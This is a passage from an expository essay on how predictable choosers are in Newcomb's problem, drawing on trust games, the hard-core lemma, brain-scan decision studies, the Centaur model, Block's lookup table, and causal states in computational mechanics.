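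In one of Kovařík and colleagues' games, Alice decides whether to trust Bob's robot with $100,000. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, Bob keeps her $100,000. Without simulation, Bob does best to make the robot defect, so Alice walks away and neither gains anything. Kovařík and colleagues describe earlier work showing that both can do better if Alice can buy a pure-strategy simulation of the robot for $2,000.

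A mixed-strategy simulation at the same price doesn't help. Bob could replace a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, and Alice would still trust it after the simulation. He could keep lowering the figure to about 83.3 per cent (100/120), where she expects to gain nothing by trusting the robot. But then she can't recover the $2,000, so she has no reason to simulate the robot, and they are back in the original game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation is similarly useless in every game where the robot sees Alice's move before making its own.

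It can help if Alice can trust the robot only partially without the robot being able to tell. Suppose that under partial trust, Alice and Bob each earn $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses $25,000 to Bob if it defects. If the robot cooperates less than about 88.2 per cent of the time, Alice will prefer partial trust, which is worse for Bob. He therefore has a reason not to let the rate fall below that figure. At that rate, full trust earns Alice about $5,900 on average, which is more than the simulation costs. In the equilibrium that Kovařík and colleagues describe, Bob still occasionally submits a robot that always defects, but both players make a profit if simulation is cheap enough.

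They also prove that mixed-strategy simulation helps in some games that combine trust with coordination. It can benefit the players more overall than pure-strategy simulation when the simulated player needs some privacy before it will cooperate. Deciding whether it would improve the outcome of an arbitrary game is *NP-hard*, which means that no efficient method works for every game unless P equals NP.

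In the first trust game, Bob isn't penalised for using a robot that cooperates only 99 per cent of the time, because Alice treats it just like one that always cooperates. Aaronson's predictor avoids this weakness by putting the million in the box with the same probability that the chooser takes one box. If she lowers that probability from 100 to 99 per cent, the chance that the box contains the million also falls to 99 per cent, and she loses an average of $9,990.

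## How much accuracy shows, and how predictable people are

A predictor that is consistently right about people who choose by a hidden calculation must have some information about what goes on inside them. But a predictor might have an excellent record because it has rarely had to predict such people.

### A limit on accuracy

If letter-counters make up a share *s* of all choosers, a predictor that can only guess about them has an accuracy of at most 1 − *s*/2. The same limit applies whenever a predictor can do no better than a coin flip on a share *s* of choices because it doesn't model the hidden process behind them. A predictor with accuracy *R* is therefore guessing on at most a share 2(1 − *R*) of choices. That share is 20 per cent at an accuracy of 0.9, 2 per cent at 0.99 and 0.02 per cent at 0.9999.

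To infer anything about modelling from accuracy, we therefore need a separate estimate of *s*. Suppose we know that 5 per cent of choosers hash a memory. A predictor that can only guess about them will be right at most 97.5 per cent of the time. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time must be right about at least four-fifths of the hashers, because even if all its mistakes were about hashers, they would cover only one in five. But if only one chooser in 1,000 hashes a memory, a predictor could be wrong about all of them and still be right 99 per cent of the time.

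The limit assumes that the predictor makes no mistakes about ordinary choosers. If it is right about only 95 per cent of them, an overall accuracy of 0.9 allows about 11 per cent of choices to look like coin flips, rather than 20 per cent. The limit also assumes that the coin is fair. If the hidden calculations lead to one box four times out of five, a predictor can forecast one box for all of these choosers and be wrong about only a fifth of them. It could then reach an accuracy of 0.9 even if half of all choices came from such calculations.

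### The hard-core lemma

It is less obvious that limited accuracy implies that some choices look like coin flips. Every predictor of a certain kind could be wrong about at least 5 per cent of people without anyone being especially hard to predict, because each predictor might be wrong about different people.

The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995 that the errors can't be scattered in this way if they persist for sufficiently powerful predictors. His *hard-core lemma* guarantees a fixed set of cases on which all somewhat weaker predictors do little better than guess. In 2005, Thomas Holenstein showed that this set can be twice as large as Impagliazzo had proved.

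Suppose three predictors are each wrong about a different tenth of the population. A majority vote among them is always right, because at most one of them is wrong about any given person. So if no predictor powerful enough to take such votes is that accurate, the weaker predictors must make many of their mistakes on the same people.

*Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025) gives the sizes for predictors that are *circuits*, or networks of logic gates. With Holenstein's improvement, the lemma goes like this:

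1. Describe each case by *n* bits, which contain everything the predictor can use, and let a fixed rule determine the choice in each case.
2. Suppose that every circuit with at most *g* gates is wrong in at least a share *d* of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases.
3. Choose a small margin γ.
4. There is then a set containing a share 2*d* of the cases on which no circuit with up to about *g*γ<sup>2</sup>/*n* gates is right more than 1/2 + γ of the time.

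The word "about" stands for a constant factor, which this example ignores. Suppose that 1,000 bits describe each chooser and that every circuit with a trillion gates mispredicts at least 5 per cent of the choosers. The lemma then guarantees a set containing 10 per cent of the choosers on which no circuit with 100,000 gates predicts correctly more than 51 per cent of the time.

The set can't in general be larger than 2*d*. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) explains that if the set has size 2*d*, a predictor that guesses inside it and is right everywhere outside it is wrong in a share *d* of all cases. Its accuracy is the earlier limit, 1 − *s*/2, with *s* equal to 2*d*.

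The proof resembles *boosting*, a machine learning method that combines many poor predictors into a good one. *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting* (2024) describes the connection. Suppose there were no hard-core set. Then on every large enough set of cases, some small circuit would do noticeably better than chance. One could take such a circuit, give more weight to the cases it gets wrong, find another small circuit that does better than chance on the reweighted cases, and repeat. Combining the circuits would produce a predictor that is wrong in less than a share *d* of cases. If this predictor has no more than *g* gates, it contradicts the second step of the lemma. *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* (2009) shows that constructions reaching the full share of 2*d* correspond to a more demanding kind of boosting.

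*Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) states the lemma for any family of predictors, not just circuits. In this version, the more powerful predictors are committees, which can consult a certain number of members of the family and combine their answers using some extra gates. The lemma then guarantees a weighting of the cases instead of a definite set. The family could be all the predictors that don't model a chooser's hidden calculation. If every committee of them is wrong about at least 5 per cent of people, the members can do little better than guess on a weighted tenth of the population.

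But the committees may have to be enormous. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* mentions a proof in which their size grows as 1/(ε<sup>12</sup>*d*<sup>6</sup>), where ε is the margin over chance and *d* is the error rate. If both are 0.1, that is 10<sup>18</sup> members, again ignoring a constant. Better proofs give far smaller committees, but some gap between the two kinds of predictor is unavoidable. *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting* gives rules that are hard for circuits of one size, yet on every set containing a constant share of the cases, some much smaller circuit beats chance by the margin γ.

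The lemma applies only if every predictor in the more powerful class is wrong at least 5 per cent of the time, so a single predictor's errors don't show that it applies. Neal's category predictor might be wrong about many people simply because its categories are crude, and a slightly better predictor might get them right. The lemma also doesn't imply that the people in the hard-core set are hashing memories or doing anything else unusual. Their choices seem random only relative to predictors below a certain size, and a larger one might be right about all of them.

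### What a track record shows

Suppose a predictor has made 300 forecasts and got them all right. If its true error rate is *e* and its errors are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − *e*)<sup>300</sup>, which is about 0.049 when *e* is 1 per cent. So at 95 per cent confidence, we can rule out only error rates above about 1 per cent. For a perfect record, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of forecasts.

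| Correct forecasts in a row | Error rates excluded at 95 per cent confidence | Share of choices that could still look like coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Above 9.5 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 300 | Above 1 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01 per cent | 0.02 per cent |

Establishing Neal's figure of 0.9999 would therefore take about 30,000 forecasts without a mistake. Aaronson's predictor has played "thousands of times" with thousands of people and has never been wrong. If that means 3,000 games, up to one chooser in 500 could still be unpredictable to it, because it could have guessed right about the few it met. Even one mistake in the 300 forecasts would noticeably weaken that record, which would then exclude only error rates above about 1.6 per cent.

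These figures apply to people like those in the record. If one person in 1,000 tries to be unpredictable, there is a 74 per cent chance that a group of 300 includes no such person, so the predictor's perfect record may be no evidence of how well it would predict one.

A chooser who has just hashed a memory needs to know how the predictor has done with people who did something similar. She would learn more from a short record with them than from a long one with everybody else. If ten choosers in a row each hash a memory, a predictor that was only guessing would have a one in 1,024 chance of being right about all of them. If the predictor is right about all ten, its accuracy for people like them is above 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Leslie's Professor Laplace is impressive for the same reason, since his chooser was trying to choose randomly.

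### Guessing the next key

People who try to choose randomly are often bad at it. Aaronson wrote a program that guessed whether a person would type "f" or "d" next. When he challenged people to try it, it was right 70 to 80 per cent of the time, because most people alternate too much and fall into other patterns. He couldn't beat it himself, even though he knew exactly how it worked. For one student, who said he "just used his free will", the program was right exactly half the time.

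This is a classroom anecdote, and Aaronson doesn't say how many people took part. But other programmers have put similar games online for anyone to try. *This Programme Can Read Your Mind* describes one that takes your last four key presses, finds each earlier time you typed the same sequence, and counts which key you pressed next. If you have just typed "fdfd", and you previously followed it with "f" six times and "d" twice, the program guesses "f".

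The program uses a short list of counts and doesn't model anything that happens inside the person. It would work equally well on a machine with the same habits. It could be right 70 per cent of the time even if 60 per cent of the presses were fair coin flips, as long as it predicted all the others correctly.

The players who took up Aaronson's challenge were trying to evade the program, and nearly all of them failed. That is some evidence against the idea that people can become unpredictable just by deciding to. But *This Programme Can Read Your Mind* notes that a player who recreates the program's model knows which key it will guess and can press the other. She is Scriven's contrapredictive chooser in a setting where she can finish the calculation, since a computer can easily count a few hundred key presses.

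The program also needs a long run of earlier presses. Newcomb's predictor usually has no record of earlier choices between the boxes, so people's inability to produce random sequences may not help it much. A chooser who decides by intuition might still be predictable in some other way.

### Brain scans before a choice

A predictor that examines someone's brain might have an advantage over one that only counts key presses. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008) asked people in a brain scanner to press a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. A new letter appeared on a screen every half-second, and the subjects remembered which one was showing when they became aware of their decision. They reported becoming aware of most decisions within a second of the press.

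The researchers trained a program to recognise the patterns of brain activity that preceded each choice. Activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, contained information about the choice seven seconds before the subjects were aware of making it. Because the scanner detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind neural activity, the information may have been there up to ten seconds before.

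Soon and colleagues write that these regions encoded the choice "with high accuracy", but the accuracy was high only compared with chance. A later review, *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, puts it at 55 to 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner. They scanned twelve students and analysed the results for eleven, each of whom made roughly 110 choices. They trained the program on nine-tenths of each person's data and tested it on the remaining tenth. At the best brain location, it was right up to 57 per cent of the time. The informative patterns differed from person to person, so a program trained on one student couldn't have been applied directly to another.

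A predictor can be 57 per cent accurate even if 86 per cent of the choices are coin flips. In *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, Lages and Jaworska (2012) trained a simple program on people's responses in earlier trials and got about the same accuracy as the brain scans. So the scans may have been detecting the sort of regularity that Aaronson's program uses.

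Bode and colleagues had looked for such regularities in their own data. Only one of 110 five-minute runs departed significantly from a random order of left and right. But each run contained only about eleven choices, so they concede that the test isn't very informative. It could easily have missed a slight tendency to alternate, which would be enough to predict the choices correctly 57 per cent of the time.

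Electrical recordings of the brain give less support for early prediction. Jeay Bizot (2023) compared choices that participants made on instruction, planned in advance or left until the last possible moment. Preparatory activity began a second or more before the last-moment presses, but a program couldn't predict which button the person would press until very shortly before the movement.

These programs all detect patterns that tend to come before one button press or the other, without modelling how the decision develops. The subjects weren't trying to evade prediction. Bode and colleagues told theirs to relax and not to plan ahead, and in earlier tests had rejected anyone who chose one button more than twice as often as the other. The experiment is a poor guide to how predictable people are in general, because it left out those with the strongest habits and gave the rest no reason to prefer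 left or right. Someone choosing between boxes of money has reasons for the choice, and may have held them for years.

Neal mentions Peter Slezak's proposal to build a Newcomb predictor from brain signals that appear 350 to 400 milliseconds before people are aware of their decision. Neal calls this ridiculous, because the chooser would have less than half a second to think after the predictor had filled the box. A predictor with a ten-second lead would have much the same problem. In Neal's version, the chooser gets plenty of time to think, along with pencil and paper.

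### An experiment with Newcomb's boxes

Shafir and Tversky's 1992 experiment is closer to the original problem. As Neal describes it, they asked 40 people several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas, then offered them a last chance to earn points. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 or none. Shafir and Tversky told the participants that a program from MIT had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. They also said that 92 per cent of the people who had taken only Box B had found the 250 points, compared with 17 per cent of those who had taken both.

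Twenty-six people took one box and fourteen took both. The program that supposedly predicted their choices didn't exist, so the experiment shows how people choose when they believe in a predictor, but doesn't directly test whether anyone can predict them. Neal guesses that Shafir and Tversky put the 250 points in every box. If so, the supposed predictor was right about the 65 per cent of participants who took one box and wrong about the rest.

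Afterwards, Shafir and Tversky looked for a rule and found a simple one, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly identified 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on. The sample is also very small, so even if they had picked the rule in advance, being right about 28 of the 40 people would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 55 to 82 per cent.

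Still, the result suggests that answers to other questions can provide some information about which boxes a person will take. The rule uses answers that participants gave before they had heard of the boxes, and it doesn't follow anyone's reasoning about them. Even if its true accuracy were only 60 per cent, EDT and CDT would conflict, since the points in this experiment put the threshold at 54 per cent.

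The participants had little reason to try to outwit the program. About a dollar was at stake, and they had already spent most of a 40-minute session answering questions. People who could win a million dollars might think harder, and Neal says the problem requires participants who think that hard. It isn't clear whether more thought would make them harder to predict. Some might discover an unusual argument, but others might become surer of the view they started with.

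### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used a single program, Centaur, to try to predict people's choices in many different experiments. They built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices. The tasks included gambling, memory tests and learning by trial and error.

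To test Centaur, Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment. Centaur received the instructions and everything a participant had done so far, then gave a probability for each possible next response. To score it, they took the natural logarithm of the probability it had given to each actual response, changed the sign and averaged over all responses. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives even odds on two options scores 0.69.

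Centaur scored 0.44 (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for these tasks. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64, 56 and 57 per cent for what the person actually did. Those percentages aren't accuracies, because a predictor that always gave 64 per cent to the right one of two options would score 0.45 but would pick the right option every time. The tasks also had different numbers of options, and some were much more predictable than others.

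Centaur did less well in some unfamiliar settings, though it still beat Llama. It scored 1.65 on an experiment on logical reasoning, a subject Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training. That score means Centaur typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of only 19 per cent.

Centaur didn't exist when these people took part, so none of them could have been trying to evade it. Their ten million choices therefore don't show how well it would predict someone who had studied its forecasts and was determined to defy them. Most of the choices also come from tasks that people repeat many times, so Centaur can often learn a participant's habits from their earlier choices.

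Whether Centaur models the process behind people's choices is more controversial, and one of Binz and colleagues' own results is a reason for caution. They used Centaur to help find a simpler model of an experiment in which people chose between two products that four experts had rated. Under a rule generated by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, people count the positive ratings and break ties by following the best expert. This rule fitted the choices much less well than Centaur did. They then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted, and saw that people sometimes followed a better expert even when the other product had more positive ratings. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies.

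The new model fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. It scored 71.7 and Centaur scored 72.5 on a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The new model is a short formula, while Centaur is a network with some 70 billion parameters. They can't both go through the same steps as the person, so a good fit isn't enough to show that either does.

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur with the brain, using scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in a game called the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a linear formula that estimated brain activity from Centaur's internal activity, then tested the formula on scans they hadn't used to fit it. Centaur's internal activity gave better estimates than Llama's, although Centaur hadn't been trained on brain data. In a second comparison, with five people reading sentences, Centaur's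 advantage was tiny and was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled all of the network's layers.

This is evidence that training on human choices made Centaur's internal activity somewhat more like the brain's. It doesn't show structural simulation, which would require Centaur to match the person's relevant states in order. The comparison averages activity within each brain region and uses a formula fitted separately to each person, which accounts for some of the match. Part of the correlation could also come from Centaur and the player responding to the same events in the game. When a player wins a reward, something is likely to change in both, even if they use the information differently.

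*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour but not of cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. The paper also argues that the same method could fit almost any data with some statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from humans. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a task where participants predicted the moves of either a person or an artificial agent. It was right 64 per cent of the time about people and only 35 per cent about the agent, much like the human participants. This doesn't answer the objection, because a network trained on human choices would be expected to reflect human habits, and the critics' point is that one trained on other data would reflect that data instead.

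*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the two-step task to make a more specific criticism. In one version, a player picks one of two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet but occasionally goes to the other, and the player looks for treasure wherever she lands. Suppose she takes the red ship, which usually goes to the red planet, but this time it lands on the green planet and she finds treasure. A *model-free* player repeats whatever was just rewarded, so she takes the red ship again. A *model-based* player works out that the green ship is more likely to get her back to the green planet, so she switches.

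Some people play one way, some the other, and many mix the two. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur play by itself, it produced the same range of strategies in similar proportions. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* accepts that this reproduces the pattern of human mistakes, but objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for working out where each ship is likely to go. So matching the choices of model-based players is not evidence that Centaur reaches them in the same way.

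A network can learn to do a calculation that nobody programmed into it, so the lack of an explicit mechanism doesn't prove that Centaur has none. Researchers would have to look inside Centaur to find out. They could check, for example, whether its internal activity represents the green planet as the green ship's likely destination before it chooses, and whether altering that representation changes the choice. Binz and colleagues leave it to future work to study in detail how Centaur processes information.

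## What a good predictor must contain

Centaur is hard to interpret because nobody designed the calculations inside it. A lookup table is much easier to understand because it just lists an answer for every question. If a table can match every choice an agent makes, then a predictor can match those choices without simulating the agent's structure.

### A table with every answer

The philosopher Ned Block described a conversational version of such a table. In Block (1981), *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, it works like this:

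1. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one of them always replies sensibly.
2. A judge types a sentence, A.
3. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
4. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

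Block imagines a machine whose programmers might write the replies that his Aunt Bertha would give. The machine could keep up a sensible conversation for an hour, whatever the judge typed, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

A table for Newcomb's problem would have one row for each internal state the chooser could be in. The chooser with three bits of memory needs only eight rows. If she is in state 100, the predictor finds the row for that state, reads "one box" and fills the opaque box. The predictor doesn't count letters as the chooser does, so none of its steps correspond to hers.

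A table for a whole person would be impossibly large. Block assumes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences, a figure he calls arbitrary. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences, which gives 10<sup>1,500</sup> conversations. The computer scientist Drew McDermott makes a more careful estimate in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He limits the judge to short messages made mostly of common words and still gets about 10<sup>367</sup> possible messages per turn. With fifty turns, the table needs more than 10<sup>17,000</sup> entries. By comparison, the observable universe has a volume of about 10<sup>185</sup> cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than any particle.

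The number of rows in a chooser's table doubles with every bit of internal state that can affect her choice. A computer uses about 300 bits to store one short line of text. If that many bits can affect her choice, the table needs about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> rows, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. The same reply works against anyone who says that prediction by definition implies structural simulation, but it doesn't show what a real predictor would be like.

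The size estimates rule out a table that distinguishes all of a person's internal states, but a small table that ignores nearly all of them is still practical. Neal's category predictor is essentially a table with one row per category, and two rows were enough for an accuracy of 0.77.

### Filling in the table

Someone had to work out the entries, and doing so might have involved simulating the agent. Block says that all the intelligence the machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. He expects they would have to imagine a definite personality with a definite history, and says they might use a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha.

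McDermott develops this into an objection. Suppose a huge team of actors stays one turn ahead of the judge, with each actor preparing Aunt Bertha's reply to a different message. The judge is clearly talking to the actors, even though they record their replies before receiving the message. The same seems true if they stay two turns ahead, or three. If they stay fifty turns ahead, they have written the entire table before the conversation starts. McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops talking to the actors, so he thinks a table made this way only relays what was in their minds.

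McDermott prefers to make the lookup table from a hypothetical computer model of Aunt Bertha. If the model runs for only an hour, it can receive only finitely many series of messages, so an automatic procedure could work out its reply to each one and store the results. McDermott regards the table as an optimized version of the model, and concludes that we should attribute to the table whatever mental states we would attribute to the model.

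It is less clear that the table would be a structural simulation. After three messages, it has reached an entry that corresponds to the model's state at that point, but the entry contains only a reply. To recover the model's state, we would have to run the model on the three messages. This is much like the clock that counts as simulating John the cook if the read-out is allowed to do all the computation.

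The objection is still right that something has to produce the table's answers. In the example above, filling in the table by running the chooser from every possible internal state would take 2<sup>300</sup> simulations, while an ordinary simulating predictor needs one. A predictor that used this table would hardly be predicting without simulation.

But people can also fill in a table without running the agent. For the agent who takes one box if *k*<sup>2</sup> + *k* is even, a programmer could write "one box" in every row, because *k*<sup>2</sup> + *k* is even for every whole number *k*. Neal's predictor fills in the rows by watching what other people choose. So a reliable table needs a source of information about the agent's choices, but whether that source is a simulation depends on the agent and on what the programmers know.

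*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If this is right, Block hasn't shown that two systems with the same behaviour can differ in intelligence. The objection makes little difference to the table for Newcomb's problem, which has to match only one choice and isn't claimed to be intelligent.

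Block also describes a predictor with much more structure than a table. It starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body and computes how they move. Another version tracks your neurons instead. Both are structural simulations of you, but at different levels of detail, so the states that count as "relevant" could differ between them even if they predict all the same behavior. Block doubts that even the particle version is intelligent. When you do philosophy, he says, it only computes trajectories that mimic your doing philosophy.

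### Causal states

A predictor with limited memory can't store a separate entry for every case, so it has to treat many different cases alike. A theorem from *computational mechanics*, a theory of pattern and prediction in physics, specifies which cases it must distinguish.

Suppose a chooser faces the boxes every day. After taking both boxes she feels greedy, so the next day she always takes one. After taking one box, she tosses a fair coin to decide what to take the next day. If 0 stands for one box and 1 for both, her choices might run 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, and there are never two 1s in a row.

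To predict her, you don't need her whole history, only her last choice:

| Last choice | Chance of one box next | Chance of both next | Share of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Both boxes | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

She takes both boxes on half of the days immediately after a one-box day and never on other days, so two-box days are half as common as one-box days.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two pasts in the same *causal state* if they support the same forecast about the whole future. In symbols, pasts *x* and *x*′ belong together if

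Pr(future | *x*) = Pr(future | *x*′)

for futures of every length. The greedy chooser has two causal states, one for each row of the table. The causal states, together with the probabilities of moving between them, make up what physicists call the process's *ε-machine*.

They measure a predictor's memory by the entropy of its states, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which state it is in. For the greedy chooser this is

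−(2/3) log<sub>2</sub>(2/3) − (1/3) log<sub>2</sub>(1/3) = 0.918 bits

It is slightly less than one bit because the two states aren't equally common.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that any predictor that forecasts as well as the causal states do must distinguish at least those states. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. A predictor with limited memory sorts pasts into groups and makes the same forecast for every past in a group.
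2. Suppose one group contains pasts from two causal states. Its forecast is then a blend of two different forecasts.
3. A blend of different forecasts leaves more uncertainty, on average, than using each forecast where it applies.
4. So a predictor that is as good as possible never puts pasts from different causal states in one group, except perhaps pasts with probability zero.

The predictor can split a causal state into smaller groups, for example by also recording the weather, but this only increases the memory it needs. It can't merge two causal states without making its forecasts worse. If it uses the least possible memory, its groups are the causal states, perhaps with different labels. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) likewise describes the ε-machine as storing less information than any other model that predicts equally well.

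A predictor that merges the greedy chooser's two states can only assign a probability of 2/3 to her taking one box, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about each choice. A predictor that distinguishes the states has one bit of uncertainty after a one-box day and none after a two-box day, an average of 0.667 bits.

This result is the best mathematical support for the idea that good predictors must have a certain internal structure. Shalizi and Crutchfield also show that the current causal state and the next choice together determine the next causal state. So as an optimal predictor follows an agent from day to day, its states map, in order, onto the causal states of her behaviour, which makes the predictor a structural simulation of the ε-machine.

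### Probabilities and correct guesses

The theorem is about predictors that give the right probabilities, whereas Newcomb's predictor only has to pick one box or two. For the greedy chooser, giving the right probabilities takes 0.918 bits of memory, but picking correctly as often as possible takes none. A predictor that picks "one box" every day is right on two-thirds of days. A predictor that knows her causal state does no better, because it is right every time after a two-box day but only half the time after a one-box day, which also comes to two-thirds overall.

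The theorem also assumes that the predictor forecasts futures of every length. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that, if only the next few steps matter, a predictor may be able to merge some causal states without losing accuracy. Suppose an agent takes one box, one box, both boxes, and repeats this forever. She has three equally common causal states, which take log<sub>2</sub> 3, or 1.585, bits. But in two of them her next choice is one box. To forecast only that choice, a predictor who can look at the record just needs to know whether her last two choices were both one box. Distinguishing those two cases takes 0.918 bits.

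The same reasoning applies to a predictor that examines the chooser's brain. We can group all the brain scans that support the same forecasts. If the predictor has to forecast only one deterministic choice, there are two groups. If it must be ready for any rule she might use, as in Aaronson's reduction, there is a group for every internal state that some rule can distinguish.

A predictor that must be able to answer more questions about the agent can merge fewer of her internal states. The theorem does not determine how many questions a Newcomb predictor must be able to answer.

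### The agent's behaviour and her machinery

Suppose another chooser produces the same pattern as the greedy one by a much more complicated process. After taking both boxes, she remembers what her grandmother said about greed and resolves to take only one the next day. On other days she thinks about the problem for an hour, and dozens of moods leave her equally likely to take one box or both. If her choices have the same probabilities as the greedy chooser's, she has the same two causal states, so an optimal predictor working from her past choices need not represent her memories, deliberation or moods.

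Shalizi and Crutchfield define a process's memory by its smallest optimal predictor because anyone can add internal states to a machine without changing what it does, so the amount of machinery isn't a property of the behaviour. Their "causal" states are causal only in the very weak sense that events of one kind regularly follow events of another. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a predictor must represent what goes on inside the agent. Showing that it must would require something like computational sourcehood, which Krumm and Müller conjecture but haven't proved.

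The theorem also assumes a *stationary* process, one whose probabilities don't change over time, so it doesn't cover a person who reads a book on decision theory and changes her mind. And it doesn't specify how a predictor should work out which causal state the process is in. The agent who repeatedly squares numbers has causal states too, but a predictor that knows the factors of the divisor can work out a distant state without working out the ones in between.

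This last omission matters most for pseudorandom choosers, because finding the causal state from a record of past choices may require trying every seed. If a chooser's generator has 2<sup>128</sup> equally likely internal states, each leading to a different sequence of choices, the process has 2<sup>128</sup> causal states and an optimal predictor needs 128 bits of memory.

A predictor that can't search the seeds sees every past as supporting the same forecast, so it has only one group of pasts and needs no memory. The same chooser therefore appears to have one state to this predictor and 2<sup>128</sup> states to one that can search the seeds.

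### Predicting can take more memory than choosing

The best predictor of an agent is also a model of how she could be producing her choices, in the sense that anything that knows the right probabilities can use them to produce choices of its own. But a smaller mechanism may be able to produce choices with the same probabilities. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the question with a mouse running from a fox. The mouse, which presumably has the smaller brain, has to generate a path that the fox has to predict.

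Ruebeck and colleagues worked out the smallest possible generator for every process in which the next binary symbol depends only on the last one. By their formulas, a predictor needs exactly one bit of memory for a chooser who repeats her previous choice 60 per cent of the time and switches 40 per cent. It has to remember whether she last took one box or both, and over a long run she does each on half the days.

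She can produce the same choices with less memory:

- After taking one box, she keeps no record. The next day she takes one box with probability 0.6 and both with probability 0.4.
- After taking both boxes, she makes a random decision there and then. One time in three, she writes herself a note that says "both". Otherwise she keeps no record.
- If she finds a note in the morning, she takes both boxes. If she doesn't, she again takes one box with probability 0.6.

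The probability that she takes both boxes again after a two-box day is therefore 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6, as it should be. She has a note on only one morning in six, so the entropy of her memory is 0.65 bits, compared with the predictor's one bit.

She saves memory because she has already done some of the randomizing. The note contains information about her next choice that her past choices don't. A predictor that could see the note would do better than the theorem's limit, which applies only to predictors that work from her past choices.

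The gap grows as the choices become more like fair coin flips. For a chooser who repeats herself 51 per cent of the time, the predictor still needs a full bit of memory, but by my calculation from Ruebeck and colleagues' formulas, she needs only about 0.14 bits. Remembering that full bit raises the predictor's accuracy from 50 per cent to 51. At exactly 50 per cent repetition, neither needs any memory. The greedy chooser and her predictor both need 0.918 bits, so there is no gap between them.

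These averages describe how far one could compress the memories of many such agents stored together. A single chooser who uses notes still needs room for a note, just as a single predictor needs a switch with two positions. So the averages don't imply that the predictor's brain is physically larger than the chooser's.

More important for simulation, the predictor's states don't map onto hers. After a two-box day, the predictor is always in the same state, whether or not she has written a note. It could make the best possible forecasts forever without tracking whether she wrote one. If it has a model of how she works, it can assign a one-in-three probability to a note, but assigning a probability to her internal state isn't the same as being in a matching state.

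### What trained networks represent

Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, treat a cognitive agent as building an ε-machine of its environment, which is an idealization. Whether real learners come to distinguish the causal states of what they predict is an empirical question that researchers can investigate by training neural networks on sources with known hidden states.

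In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict the next symbol emitted by sources with a few hidden states. The networks were given only the symbols. An ideal observer of such a source would keep a running estimate of how likely each hidden state is, just as the predictor above gives a one in three chance of a note. With three hidden states, each possible estimate is a point in a triangle, and for some sources the points form a fractal.

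Shai and colleagues found that they could recover these estimates, including their fractal pattern, from the network's internal activity with a linear formula. A network is unlikely to produce that pattern by accident. The activity also carried information about the future beyond the next symbol, although the network was trained only to predict the next symbol. For some sources, the estimates were spread across several layers rather than available in the last one.

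This is good evidence that the theorem describes something real learners do, at least for simple sources. It also supports the limited structural claim that these networks track what an ideal observer would believe about the source's hidden states. But the network usually can't determine which hidden state the source is in, so it doesn't go through the same states as the source.

A good predictor also doesn't have to revise its beliefs after each symbol in turn, as an ideal observer would. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that a transformer's first layer does a partial version of the calculation by combining evidence from many earlier symbols in parallel, and that later layers refine the result.

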